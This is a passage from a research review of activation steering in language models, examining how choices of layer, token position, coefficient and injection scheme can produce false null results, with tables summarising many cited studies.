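A null result at a late layer may only mean that the steering was too weak, which might also explain part of the drop near layer 17 in Llama 2.

Shih and colleagues found that a steering vector can be far too short to work even when it is as long as the activation difference between real prompts. They compared prompts containing correct worked examples with prompts in which they had shuffled the answers. At the steering layer, activations at the final token differed by a median length of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. Function vectors scaled to those lengths had almost no effect, while the vectors that worked were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

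Replacing the final token's whole activation at that layer with the one from the correct prompt also failed, achieving less than 2% of the gain from replacing the activation at that layer and every later one. That comparison is demanding, because replacing the last layer's output guarantees the correct prompt's prediction for the next token. The single replacement probably failed because the final token kept attending to the shuffled examples in later layers. These injections were at layers 7 and 8, so an insufficient dose isn't a problem only at late layers.

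Steering strength doesn't explain the handoff from the last word to the newline in Gemma-3-27B well. If steering generally weakened with depth, it should have weakened at both positions, but the same coefficient worked at the newline in the layers where it had stopped working at the last word.

In *Line of Sight*, steering the image tokens had less effect at deeper layers. Dose alone doesn't explain this, because erasing those tokens after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the replies. A large enough vector might still have drawn attention back to them.

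Late injections can also be too strong. Khindkar and Povarova asked Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, about its own instructions while adding a vector for harmful requests at the final prompt token. They counted terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" per 100 tokens of the reply. A strength of 1 shifts the activation by the natural gap between harmful and ordinary prompts. Without steering, the rate was 1.72. An asterisk marks conditions in which at least 40% of replies had become incoherent:

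| Layer | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1.0 | Strength 1.5 | Strength 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.79 | 6.37 | 5.43 | 4.45 |
| 16 | 4.29 | 2.32 | 1.55* | 1.34* |
| 18 | 2.71 | 1.99 | 0.00* | 0.00* |
| 20 | 1.79 | 0.30* | 0.00* | 0.00* |

The best layer depends on the steering strength. At strength 1, the effect peaks at layer 12 and is nearly gone by layer 16, which could easily be mistaken for a sign that the model makes its decision between those layers. But at strength 0.5, layer 16 works best. At layer 20, the lowest strength barely changed the wording and the next one up made the text incoherent, so raising the strength in response to the null result would have made the output worse.

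These figures come from only ten prompts, and Khindkar and Povarova consider the steered text coherent only at layer 12 with the two lower strengths. But the larger model, Gemma-2-9B, showed the same pattern. Its replies stayed coherent at layer 20 up to strength 2, while at layer 31 a strength of 1.5 made every reply degenerate. If researchers raise the strength at a late layer in small steps until the text breaks down, and see no effect before then, insufficient strength is no longer a good explanation for the null result.

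## How does the choice of token create or hide an effect?

A layer sweep usually keeps the token position fixed, so a researcher can test every layer of a model and still get a false null by using the wrong token. The token matters both when the researcher reads activations to build the vector and when they add the vector. A vector built from the wrong token will fail wherever the researcher adds it, but a good vector added at the wrong token may start working once the researcher moves it, adds it at more tokens or makes it larger.

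### What the activations at each token contain

Contrastive activation addition computes the vector from activations at the answer letter, so the vector reflects only how the model identifies that letter as A or B and attends to the option it labels. In the earliest layers, the model may have only identified the letter, which would explain why Llama 2's activations separated by letter in earlier layers than they separated by behaviour. Because the researcher supplies the letter, the vector reflects how the model processes a choice already made for it.

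The last prompt token differs from the others because the model produces the first word of its reply there. This makes it a natural place to extract a refusal direction, and Arditi and colleagues took theirs from it in nine of 13 models. It's less obvious that a trait such as dry humour, which may not appear until the third sentence of the reply, would be fully represented at that point.

Other template tokens can carry information too, and how much they carry depends on the layer. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied how Gemma 3 4B represents whether the speaker is the default assistant, an assigned role such as a janitor or a dog, or a character in a story. The study collected sparse autoencoder features at pronouns and at the five template tokens around the start of the reply, then kept the features that distinguished these settings. At the newline just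 before the reply, 18 features remained at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22. Each layer has a different autoencoder, so the counts are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that the same token can carry little of this information early in the network and much more later.

Persona vectors are usually computed from activations averaged over the reply. This average captures whatever stays constant while the model writes, but dilutes anything that appears at only a few tokens. Danilov and colleagues found two features that push the model towards speaking as an immersed character instead of a detached assistant. One was active on 21 to 43% of tokens, in continuous stretches of character speech. The other was active on only 1 to 3% of tokens, mostly at the newline before the reply. An average over all tokens would reduce the second feature to no more than 3% of its usual strength,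 and an average over the reply alone would mostly miss it. Steering with either feature changed how the model spoke, so a researcher who relied on averages could overlook a feature that has a causal effect.

### Changing only the source of the activations

These differences matter because not every source gives a usable vector. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the source of the activations and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. They used three kinds of text: a prompt that asks for a behaviour, the same prompt followed by a reply that shows it, and the reply alone. From each text they took either the last token's activations or the average over all tokens.

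They turned the activations into vectors by several standard methods, including the difference of means, and added the vectors only while the model was generating. The 20 targets included mentioning coffee, writing with many emoji, refusing, and giving nonsensical answers. A reply counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. For each source they searched over extraction layers, injection layers and strengths and kept the best result:

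| Source text | Tokens used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | Last | 34% | 51% | 59% |
| Prompt only | Average | 16% | 40% | 44% |
| Prompt and reply | Last | 6% | 21% | 47% |
| Prompt and reply | Average | 23% | 53% | 52% |
| Reply only | Last | 8% | 24% | 33% |
| Reply only | Average | 12% | 19% | 28% |

In Llama, extracting the steering vectors from the end of the reply instead of the end of the prompt cut the success rate from 34% to 6%, and no layer or strength in the search made up for the drop. A researcher who had only the vectors from the end of the reply could easily conclude that Llama has no steerable representation of most of these behaviours. The best extraction site also differed between models. In Qwen, the average over prompt and reply did slightly better than the last prompt token.

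Ye and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model is about to generate. Just before a behaviour starts, the activations have to contain whatever will produce it. At the end of a finished reply, the behaviour is visible in the text, but the model has little left to generate. An average over the reply falls in between, because activations partway through an emoji-heavy answer still contain what will produce more emoji.

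They looked for the same pattern in 16 word tasks, such as giving antonyms, that are complete once the answer appears. Vectors from the token before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included the answer. But the text with the answer was just a pair such as "big" and "small", while the prompts for the other vectors also contained an instruction, worked examples or both. Some of the advantage may have come from these fuller prompts rather than the choice of token.

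Another of their tests suggests that the explanation is right but incomplete. From the vectors averaged over prompt and reply, they removed the component along a direction computed from activations just before the behaviour begins. Success rates fell by 35 to 41%, so well over half of the steering effect remained.

The study also doesn't show whether the two most common recipes use the wrong tokens, because Ye and colleagues tested neither exactly. One recipe uses the answer letter of a multiple-choice question, but none of their sources ended in one. The other, persona vectors, averages over the reply's tokens while a system prompt is still in the context. Ye and colleagues either included the prompt in the average or left it out of the context. They note that the original persona-vector study reached a different conclusion about source text, for a small set of traits.

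A good extraction token can still give a poor vector if the researcher subtracts the wrong baseline, because the activation just before a reply also reflects the user's question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues compared full prompts, containing an instruction and examples, with the same prompts cut down to the final question and the opening words of the answer. The last-token activations of the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma and 0.82 in Qwen, but only 0.55 in Llama. Subtracting the activations from the cut-down prompts, instead of those from ordinary negative examples, raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 58% to 73% in Qwen and from 35% to 55% in Llama.

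### A token that is easy to read but hard to steer

The best token to steer isn't always the last one before the behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (Tang, Duan and Cai, 2026) studied models that write multiple-choice questions. The models tend to put the correct answer in the same position; Llama 3.2 3B, for example, favours option A. For 200 questions whose answer was A, Tang and colleagues tried to move the answer to B by steering a single token of the question, before the model had written the options.

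At the question's second-to-last token, a difference-of-means vector moved the answer to B in just over 22% of cases at layer 13, and the neighbouring layers also worked well. At the last token, the same method's results varied from layer to layer without a clear pattern. The best result at that token was 16 to 17%, at layers 1 and 2, using a classifier's weights as the vector. Random vectors of matched length moved 8 to 10% of answers at layer 13, so some of the measured effect is not specific to the concept.

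Tang and colleagues suggest that punctuation may be responsible. The last token is usually a question mark, and if its activations vary little between questions, a vector computed there will contain little information. But in most of the models they tested, the last token was among the best places for their probes to predict where the correct answer would go, so the information does seem to be available there. As with layers, a token where probes can read information may therefore still be a poor place to steer.

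The later tokens may also attend only weakly to the question mark. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers always added a vector at the token it came from. Adding the second-to-last token's vector at the question mark would show whether the extraction site or the injection site was the problem. Steering also made the model word some questions differently, which may explain some of the changes in the answer.

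### One coefficient, four injection schemes

Researchers commonly add a vector at all the prompt tokens, at the last prompt token only, at all the generated tokens, or at every token. These schemes need very different coefficients. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, used all four with difference-of-means vectors from the last prompt token, so the extraction site stayed the same. For each scheme they looked for the smallest coefficient at which most replies started to become corrupted or incoherent, and used it as the maximum:

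| Where the vector is added | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All generated tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a researcher finds that a coefficient of 2 works well when steering every token of Llama 2, then uses the same coefficient to steer only the last prompt token. That is 2.5% of the maximum strength the model can tolerate there, so a null result would be unsurprising. If the researcher instead started with a coefficient of 40 at the last prompt token, which is half the maximum, and then steered every token, the coefficient would be 13 times the maximum and would almost certainly produce gibberish. A researcher who ran both schemes at one coefficient might conclude that the concept has a causal role at some tokens and not at others, when the only difference was how strong the coefficient was relative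 to each scheme's maximum.

The table lists only the top of each usable range, not the smallest coefficient that makes the concept appear, so a coefficient of 2 at the last prompt token might still have an effect. The values are also round numbers chosen by trial and error, and Gao and colleagues generated no more than 32 tokens per reply.

Part of the difference arises because a vector added at many tokens produces roughly the sum of its effects at each one, as the first-order formula implies. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models tolerated the same coefficient at every generated token as at the last prompt token alone. The prompt appears to be more fragile than the reply. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that every token of the reply depends on the model's representation of the question, and steering the whole prompt distorts all of that representation.

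A fairer comparison would tune the coefficient for each scheme until the replies are equally coherent. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for persona traits and found no substantial difference between steering only the reply and steering both the question and the reply.

### When later tokens don't read the steered token

Tuning the coefficient doesn't help if no computation that affects the reply attends to the steered token. At layer 9, Danilov and colleagues found four features that make the model drop its role and comment on the task as an assistant, for instance by describing how it would play the part. They steered these features in conversations where the model had already replied in character. Three of the four could make it drop the role, but only if the steering covered at least part of the user's next message.

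A study that steered only the generated tokens, as contrastive activation addition does, would have found no such effect in these conversations. The researchers suggest that the model determines who should answer while it processes the user's message. If so, steering the reply comes too late to change this, even at a layer that works.

An intervention at one token can also fail because later tokens can get the same information elsewhere. Suppose five tokens carry a concept equally and an attention head gives each a weight of 0.2. Erasing the concept at one token removes a fifth of what the head picks up, which may be too little to change the reply. The original words are also still in the prompt, so later layers may compute the concept again. This would explain why changing single tokens between two key positions had no effect in the vision-language model described earlier, even though the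 information had to pass through that stretch.

Redundancy limits removing a concept more than adding one. A researcher adding a vector at one of the five tokens can make it five times as long to compensate for the token's low weight, but ablation can't remove more than all of the concept there, which limits its effect. Ablating at every token avoids this limit. A null from directional ablation at a single token is therefore weaker evidence than a null from adding a vector there over a wide range of strengths.

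When several tokens carry the same information redundantly, a sweep that changes one token at a time may find no effect at any of them. This differs from the handoff that Ma and Rui found, where information about the rhyme moved from the last word to the newline. After a handoff, changing a single token still works, and a sweep over tokens can find it.

### A prompt doesn't push every token equally

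Most steering studies add the same vector with the same coefficient at every token they steer. An instruction in the prompt, however, affects some tokens more than others. In the replies Heyman and Vandeputte examined, an instruction to be sycophantic changed Llama 3.2 3B's activations at layer 16 strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

Averaging a steering vector over tokens could produce a null result if the effect is concentrated in a few of them. Suppose an instruction shifts 10 tokens of a 100-token reply by 10 units along some direction and doesn't shift the other 90. The average shift is 1 unit, so a researcher who adds this average at every token gives the 10 important tokens only a tenth of their original shift. Multiplying the vector by 10 would restore the full shift, but it would also shift the other 90 tokens by 10 units each, and the text might become incoherent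 before the concept appears.

To allow for this, Heyman and Vandeputte let the strength depend on the activation at each token:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v

λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

Here w and b are learned along with v, and λ is zero wherever the model should leave the token alone. They tested this on formatting instructions, such as writing in a particular layout, by removing the instruction from the prompt and trying to reproduce its effect through steering at one layer. The table shows how often the replies followed the instruction:

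| Model | No steering | Same strength at every token | Strength set for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 11.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.6% | 10.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% | 13.4% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.8% | 19.0% | 62.7% |

In the first two models, uniform steering showed no effect at a layer where distributing the same kind of push differently across tokens worked more than half the time. This looks like strong evidence that uniform steering can hide an effect, but the null may be partly due to the steering strength. The researchers fixed α at 1 for this test, and uniform steering barely changed the text's coherence in either model, so they probably could have steered more strongly. Uniform steering also worked when applied at every layer, scoring 61.9% in Phi-3-mini and 36.9% in Gemma 2 2B.

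Uniform steering hurt persona traits much less. At the same level of coherence, setting the strength for each token raised average trait scores from 79 to 91 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 72 to 83 in Qwen2.5 7B. Formatting instructions depend heavily on a few tokens, perhaps because they matter only where a line or section begins, while a trait can show in almost any sentence.

### How few tokens are enough?

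In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered a random selection of tokens, deciding independently at each token whether to add the vector. They chose the coefficient that worked best when steering every token and kept it when steering fewer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the reduction in toxic text that they got from steering all of them.

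The same model had to be steered on more tokens to express fear or sadness. It took about 70% of the tokens to get just over 75% of the full effect, close to what one would expect if each steered token contributed equally. Reducing toxicity may take fewer steered tokens because a reply that starts out harmless tends to stay harmless, or because measured toxicity can't fall below zero. When the researchers retuned the coefficient for fear, the best value tended to rise as they steered fewer tokens. This agrees with the coefficients Gao and colleagues used, and it means that researchers who steer fewer tokens should expect to need a larger vector.

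Eshraghi and colleagues also tried steering a block of 32 or 64 tokens at the start of the prompt. At a ratio of 0.5, scattered steering increased fear about twice as much as steering the 32-token block did. But for each prompt, the researchers randomly chose to steer either the whole block or none of it, so a ratio of 0.5 left half of the prompts unsteered. The difference therefore doesn't show that early tokens are worse places to steer.

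Zhu and Zhu steered only the last prompt token, or that token and the next four. They tested four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on refusing harmful requests, positive sentiment, politeness and two rules for formatting answers to mathematics problems. Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and lowered the models' scores on general tests less.

The formatting rules are the most informative case because early steering still affected how the model presented its final answer, which came after a long stretch of unsteered reasoning. Zhu and Zhu can't say whether the change persists in the model's activations or in the words it leads the model to write. Steering throughout the reply sometimes had a stronger effect, so a null result from steering one token doesn't rule out an effect from steering more.

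The choice of tokens still matters when the number is small. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained a separate vector for each injection scheme and scored how well the replies expressed a target concept, on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token of prompt and reply | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.27 |
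| Every prompt token | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| First four prompt tokens | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Last four prompt tokens | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| First two and last two prompt tokens | 0.82 | 1.14 | 1.33 |

Steering the last four tokens of the prompt worked better than steering the first four in all three models. This may be partly because the first few tokens can't attend to the question that follows them, and in many chat templates they are the same for every prompt. Steering the whole prompt expressed the concept most strongly but gave the worst text overall.

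The prompts in this test averaged 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens made up between a fifth and a third of a typical prompt. Bao and colleagues also tested prompts of about 1,000 tokens, using a score that combines the concept with fluency and relevance. On these, steering four tokens scored lower than steering every token in both Gemma models (0.36 against 0.66 and 0.49 against 0.64), but still scored higher in Qwen (1.04 against 0.75). In a long prompt, the four steered tokens share the model's attention with many more unsteered ones, so a scheme that works on short questions could give a null result on long documents.

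Bao and colleagues warn that a vector made for steering every token can't be reused as is at a few prompt tokens, because the best direction is different and the coefficient would need retuning. Zhu and Zhu, however, got good results from ordinary difference-of-means vectors at one token after choosing a new coefficient for each scheme. The coefficient may therefore be a more common obstacle than the direction, although the two studies used different concepts and models.

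### Before the reasoning or during it

In an ordinary chat model, the answer starts right after the last prompt token, but a reasoning model may first write hundreds of tokens of chain of thought. Its answer could be determined at the end of the prompt, during the reasoning or at the switch to the final reply.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the point at which refusal is determined in four open reasoning models. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five answers from each chain. If the outcome had been determined by the end of the prompt, the choice of chain would have made no difference. In all four models, the answers varied much less once the chain was fixed, so for many prompts the reasoning text helped determine the outcome.

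For 32 prompts per model whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning, they also regenerated the text from successive points in it. In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences settled most outcomes, and often the first sentence was enough. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. These prompts were chosen because the reasoning mattered for them, so they don't show how often this happens in general.

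Yamaguchi and colleagues then computed refusal directions both from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and from the average over the whole chain of thought. Intervening on these directions changed how often each of the four models refused, but less reliably than the same method does in chat models that answer immediately. They conclude that refusal is less clearly localized in reasoning models.

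A weak result from the end of the prompt is harder to interpret in a reasoning model, because the model may not have decided yet. An average over the chain of thought can also be hard to interpret, because if one early sentence settles the outcome, the average mixes the tokens where the model was deciding with many more that it wrote afterwards. Zhu and Zhu's formatting results show that steering at the end of the prompt can still affect an answer after reasoning, so the best location probably depends on the concept.

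Sampling can also hide an effect. When different chains of thought from the same prompt lead to opposite answers, one reply per prompt gives a noisy measurement, and a modest steering effect may be impossible to detect. Generating several chains per prompt, with and without the vector, would separate the effect of steering from random variation in the opening sentence.

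## How often is a failed steering result a failure of location?

Nobody seems to have counted. A direct answer would need a list of published null results and a repeat of each one at other layers and tokens, and no such census appears to exist. The nearest evidence comes from studies that steered many concepts with one choice of site and then with a better one. Their success rates give the share of failures that the better choice recovered:

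share recovered = (new success rate − old success rate) / (100% − old success rate)

If steering works for 60 of 100 concepts and a better choice of layer or token position raises that to 80, then 20 of the 40 failures, or half, were failures of location. This share is hard to compare across studies because it depends on what the researchers counted as a failure and how good their original choice was.

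### A different token at each layer

The largest comparison of this kind covers 512 concepts. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards about a hundred concepts in each of five classes: fears, places to love, personas such as Einstein, kinds of expert, and moods. To build a vector, they took 400 statements such as "Life is what you make it" and put an instruction before half of them, for example to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. They then read the activations at one of the four template tokens that end the prompt: the marker that opens the assistant's header, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a newline.

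Earlier work on the same concepts used the closing marker at every layer. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead used whichever of the four tokens attended most strongly to the instruction at each layer, because they expected that token to carry the most information about the concept. They couldn't test every combination, since four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³², or about 18 quintillion.

GPT-4o judged the steered model's answers to five questions per concept, and the average success rate rose from 49.3% to 78.2% with the new tokens. The change eliminated about 57% of the failures (28.9 of 50.7 percentage points). The prompts, the method for fitting the vectors, the coefficients and the steered layers all stayed the same, which leaves the choice of token as the explanation.

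The gain was very uneven:

| Class | Closing marker at every layer | Attention-guided token | Failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 10.3% | 72.7% | 70% |
| Places | 20.0% | 77.9% | 72% |
| Experts | 54.7% | 78.6% | 53% |
| Personas | 62.5% | 62.7% | under 1% |
| Moods | 99.0% | 99.0% | 0% |

How often steering appears to fail because of the wrong token depends on which concepts are studied. Most failures to steer fears seem to come from the wrong token, but the choice of token seems to hardly matter for personas.

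The 57% also depends on a weak baseline. Reading the opening marker at every layer already gave 61.3%, and the attention-guided tokens recovered 44% of the remaining failures. The fitting method matters too. Switching from the closing marker to the attention-guided tokens recovered 56% of failures with a difference of means but only 18% with linear regression.

In some of these failures, steering had an effect, but not the intended one. Davarmanesh and colleagues steered the model towards a fear of bacteria and asked it for the scariest thing in the world. The model described a never-ending nightmare full of screams when they used the vector from the closing marker, and tapeworms in contaminated water when they used the attention-guided vector. The first answer counts as a failure because the judge checks for the specific fear.

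The experiment also tests only the extraction site. Davarmanesh and colleagues added vectors at every token in layers 2 to 32, so they had little chance of missing a good injection site. Someone who injects at a single layer could also fail by choosing the wrong one, and this study doesn't measure how often that happens.

Many of the remaining failures had nothing to do with location. The original fitting method labelled each prompt only by whether it contained the instruction. When Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced those labels with the token's attention to the instruction, success rose from 78.2% to 94.8%, eliminating about three-quarters of the failures left after choosing better tokens. They kept the same tokens and layers, and trying a wider range of coefficients with the old labels made almost no difference.

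### Searching over layer and strength together

Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that much of the apparent failure of rank-1 steering (steering with a single vector) is a failure to find a layer and coefficient that work. In their view, most concepts have such a setting, but finding it can take many attempts. A study that uses one layer and one coefficient for every concept can therefore mistake a bad setting for a bad vector.

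They tested 20 concepts, from hedging and sycophancy to an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each concept, they built persona vectors from five pairs of prompts and 100 questions, which gives 500 activation differences per layer. Another model scored the steered replies to 100 new questions, and the overall score was

U = ½ (concept score + coherence score)

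with both parts on a scale from 0 to 100. A search program then looked for the layer and coefficient with the highest U. It used the results so far to pick each new setting, and it had 50 trials to spend on all the layers and nine coefficients between 0.5 and 4.5.

To narrow the search, Robertson and colleagues measured prompt-boundary alignment, which is how well the 500 differences agree at the last prompt token:

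A(ℓ) = average of cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all pairs of differences at layer ℓ

A is 1 if the differences all point the same way and near 0 if they point in unrelated directions. Like the Linear Accessibility Profile, it can be computed without steering. Steering tended to work at layers with high alignment. When Robertson and colleagues limited the search to the 15 best-aligned layers, the number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score fell 39.8%, from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score changed by only 0.16 points on average.

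The shortcut can also miss good layers, and it noticeably lowered the best score in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, alignment was highest in early layers, but steering worked best at layers 24 and 25. The restricted search never tried those layers, so its best score was about nine points lower. In cases like this, alignment at the prompt boundary has little relation to alignment in the response-averaged activations. Researchers can check for this mismatch in advance. Adding the layers with the highest alignment in the response-averaged activations to the search cut the number of such failures from eight to four.

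Using a fixed layer would be more misleading in some models than in others. In Gemma 3 27B, the best layer was 30 for eight of the 20 concepts and within two layers of 30 for 14 of them, so a researcher who always used layer 30 would often have been close. In Llama 3.3 70B, the best layers ranged from 5 to 45, and no block of five adjacent layers contained the best one for more than seven concepts. For some concepts, though, a wide range of layers worked well.

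Robertson and colleagues don't report how many concepts failed at a standard setting and then succeeded after a search, so their study has no figure to compare with the 57%. In Gemma 3 27B, 15 trials of their search beat a grid of 39 settings that covered every fifth layer. However, the grid's coefficients stopped at 3, and the best coefficient was higher than that for eight of the 20 concepts. Some of the search's advantage may therefore come from stronger steering rather than better layers.

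Steering still worked poorly for some concepts, even at the best setting the search found. A perfectly fluent reply with no trace of the concept gets a U of 50. In Gemma 3 27B, the lowest best score for any concept was 74.2, but in Gemma 2 2B, the best scores for "evil" and self-deprecation were only 55.3 and 57.2. Even these figures are probably too high, because Robertson and colleagues chose the settings and scored them on the same 100 questions, without correcting for the number of settings they tried.

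They trace part of the remaining difficulty to what they call granularity:

G = (average agreement within a question) / (average agreement over all pairs)

When G is well above 1, different prompts agree on a direction for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question. The averaged vector then fits no question well, whichever layer the researcher adds it to. Across the 60 combinations, granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best score. That would account for only about a fifth of the variation, but it still weakens the claim that failures are mostly due to inadequate search.

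### Different layers for different prompts

Even the best layer for a concept may be wrong for a particular prompt. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 sets of multiple-choice questions on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat. For every question, they measured how the model's preference for the target answer changed as they raised the steering coefficient from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the target answer.

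Tan and colleagues tested every layer on separate questions and chose the one that worked best on average. The best layer was much the same for many datasets, so they used layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. They always added the vector at the last token. Their failures could therefore still come from choosing the wrong token, or from using a layer that suits most questions but not all.

Some of their results suggest other causes. In certain datasets, much of the variation came from whether the target answer was A or B, or "Yes" or "No", although they had balanced both in the examples used to build the vectors. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model also tended to be hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77. For badly chosen layers to be the main cause, the choice would have to be bad for the same behaviours in two quite different models. That's possible,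 but a problem with the questions or the concepts seems more likely.

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, used 13 of these datasets to test whether each question has its own best layer. They first built a toy model to show that the best layer can differ between inputs. Adding the vector at the model's first layer raises one input's score from 1 to 3, while adding it at the second layer lowers the score to 0. For another input, adding the vector at the first layer lowers the score from 1 to 0, while adding it at the second raises the score to 6.

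For real models, they trained a small network to read a question and predict the best layer for it. Their baseline was the best single layer for each behaviour, from a sweep of the whole model. Any gain therefore comes on top of what an ordinary layer sweep would find. They also tried changing the vector instead of the layer, using a network that predicts a separate vector for each question and adding it at one swept layer. The table gives the share of questions with a positive slope, and brackets show the share of failures that each change recovered:

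| Model | One vector, one layer | One vector, layer chosen per question | Vector chosen per question, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 75.4% | 84.6% (37%) | 89.9% (59%) |
| Qwen1.5 14B Chat | 83.3% | 85.4% (13%) | 87.5% (25%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 52.4% | 78.2% (54%) | 77.5% (53%) |

Steering hardly worked on Qwen3, even at the best fixed layer. The slope was positive for 52.4% of questions, and a useless vector would produce a positive slope for about half of them by chance. A researcher could sweep all 64 layers of that model, report a near-null, and still miss an effect that appears when the layer varies with the question.

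However, some of the gain may come from letter bias and have little to do with where the model represents the behaviour. The network's input includes the whole question, with the letter assigned to each answer. If the vector favours A at one layer and B at another, the network could learn to pick the layer that favours the right letter. Tan and colleagues found that letter biases of this kind are common.

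The gains were mostly smaller when Gadgil and colleagues replaced the answer letters with full-length replies. They measured whether steering made a truthful or safe reply more likely than a false or unsafe one. Across two datasets and three models, choosing the layer for each question recovered between 2% and 16% of failures in five of the six cases, and 53% in the sixth, which was truthfulness in Qwen3 32B.

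The last two columns of the table also show why it's hard to attribute a failure to location. In all three models, changing the vector worked about as well as changing the layer, or better. Many of the same questions may respond to either change, so the shares for layer, token, vector and strength can't be treated as separate parts of a 100% total.

### Failures that remain after every layer

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) come closest to measuring how often steering still fails after a layer sweep. They tested function vectors on 11 word tasks, such as antonyms, capitals and translation, in up to 36 models from 14 families. They built each vector from the attention heads that mattered most for the task and tried adding it at every layer. A reasonable standard for success is that the vector recovers at least half of the accuracy the model gets from five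 worked examples.

With the usual strength and number of heads, 47% of model-task combinations met this standard at their best layer. When Da Silva and colleagues also searched over strength and number of heads, 76% did. More than half of the failures that remained after a full layer sweep were therefore due to the size or construction of the vector.

The other 24% failed at every layer, strength and number of heads tested. A related method, which replaces the activation instead of adding to it, failed in 31% of combinations after a search over layers alone. These figures are optimistic because they come from the best setting for each combination. But the search didn't cover token positions, so steering at a different token might have worked in some of the failed cases. The results also come from simple word tasks, and traits may not show the same pattern.

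### How studies choose where to steer

The probability that a null result is false also depends on how the researchers chose the site. Robertson and colleagues point out that earlier studies of steering reliability usually fixed one layer, one coefficient or a small hand-picked set. Their examples include AxBench, a large benchmark of steering methods, and Braun's study of unreliable vectors.

Some recent work still chooses the injection location by convention. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to report when someone injects a concept into their activations. They injected each vector about two-thirds of the way through the model, at the final prompt token, because earlier work suggested that it would have the most influence there. They also tested other depths in two of their seven models and other tokens in one.

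The table compares this with other studies of models' traits, attitudes and self-monitoring. It is an illustration, not a sample, so it can't show how common each practice is:

| Study | What the researchers steered | How they chose the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Concepts for the model to detect | Convention, with some checks of other sites |
| Walsh and Barkett | Paper versus settled outcomes | One layer and token, with a sweep left for later |
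| *Stories in Space* | Emotion ratings of stories | Probe accuracy, then a range of layers after the first site failed |
| Yang and colleagues | Sycophancy | Sweep of every third layer for written replies |
| *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* | Personality tendencies | Sweep of every layer at several strengths |
| Robertson and colleagues | 20 traits and topics | Joint search over layer and coefficient |
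| McKenzie and colleagues | Unrelated topics, to see whether the model recovers | The layer with the clearest recoveries, after seeing results |

A null result is least reliable when steering was tested at only one fixed layer and token position. But choosing the layer and position after seeing the results can exaggerate an effect.

### What range does the evidence allow?

Choosing a better layer or token position recovered between 2% and 57% of failures across whole benchmarks. The 57% figure comes from changing the extraction token, and the lower ones mostly come from improving on a layer the researchers had already chosen with a sweep. The range is wider for single classes of concept, from 0% for moods to about 70% for fears and places.

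None of these figures measures the most common worry, that someone chose a single injection layer in advance and chose badly. The share of failures due to location could be higher there, because a guessed layer is a worse starting point than one chosen by a sweep. Yang and colleagues' false null at layer 12 shows that such mistakes happen, but not how often.

The benchmarks also push up the share of failures due to location, compared with real research, because they consist largely of concepts that models can readily act out when prompted, such as being cheerful or afraid of snakes. When researchers test whether a model has some trait at all, the trait may not exist, and then no site will work.

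The share of null results that are false depends on how many of the tested concepts drive behaviour, as a rough calculation shows. In the 512-concept benchmark, steering at the usual token scored 28.9 points below the 78.2 achieved with attention-guided tokens, a shortfall of 37%. Suppose a team tests 100 concepts at a site that misses 37% of real effects and never gives a false positive. If 90 of the concepts drive behaviour, the team will get about 33 false nulls and 10 true ones, so 77% of its nulls will be false. If only 20 do, it will get about 7 false nulls and 80 true ones, so 8% will be false.

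The site is equally bad in both cases. The cases differ in how many of the concepts were real to begin with, and a researcher with a single null result doesn't know that number.

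## Which null results are not explained by location?

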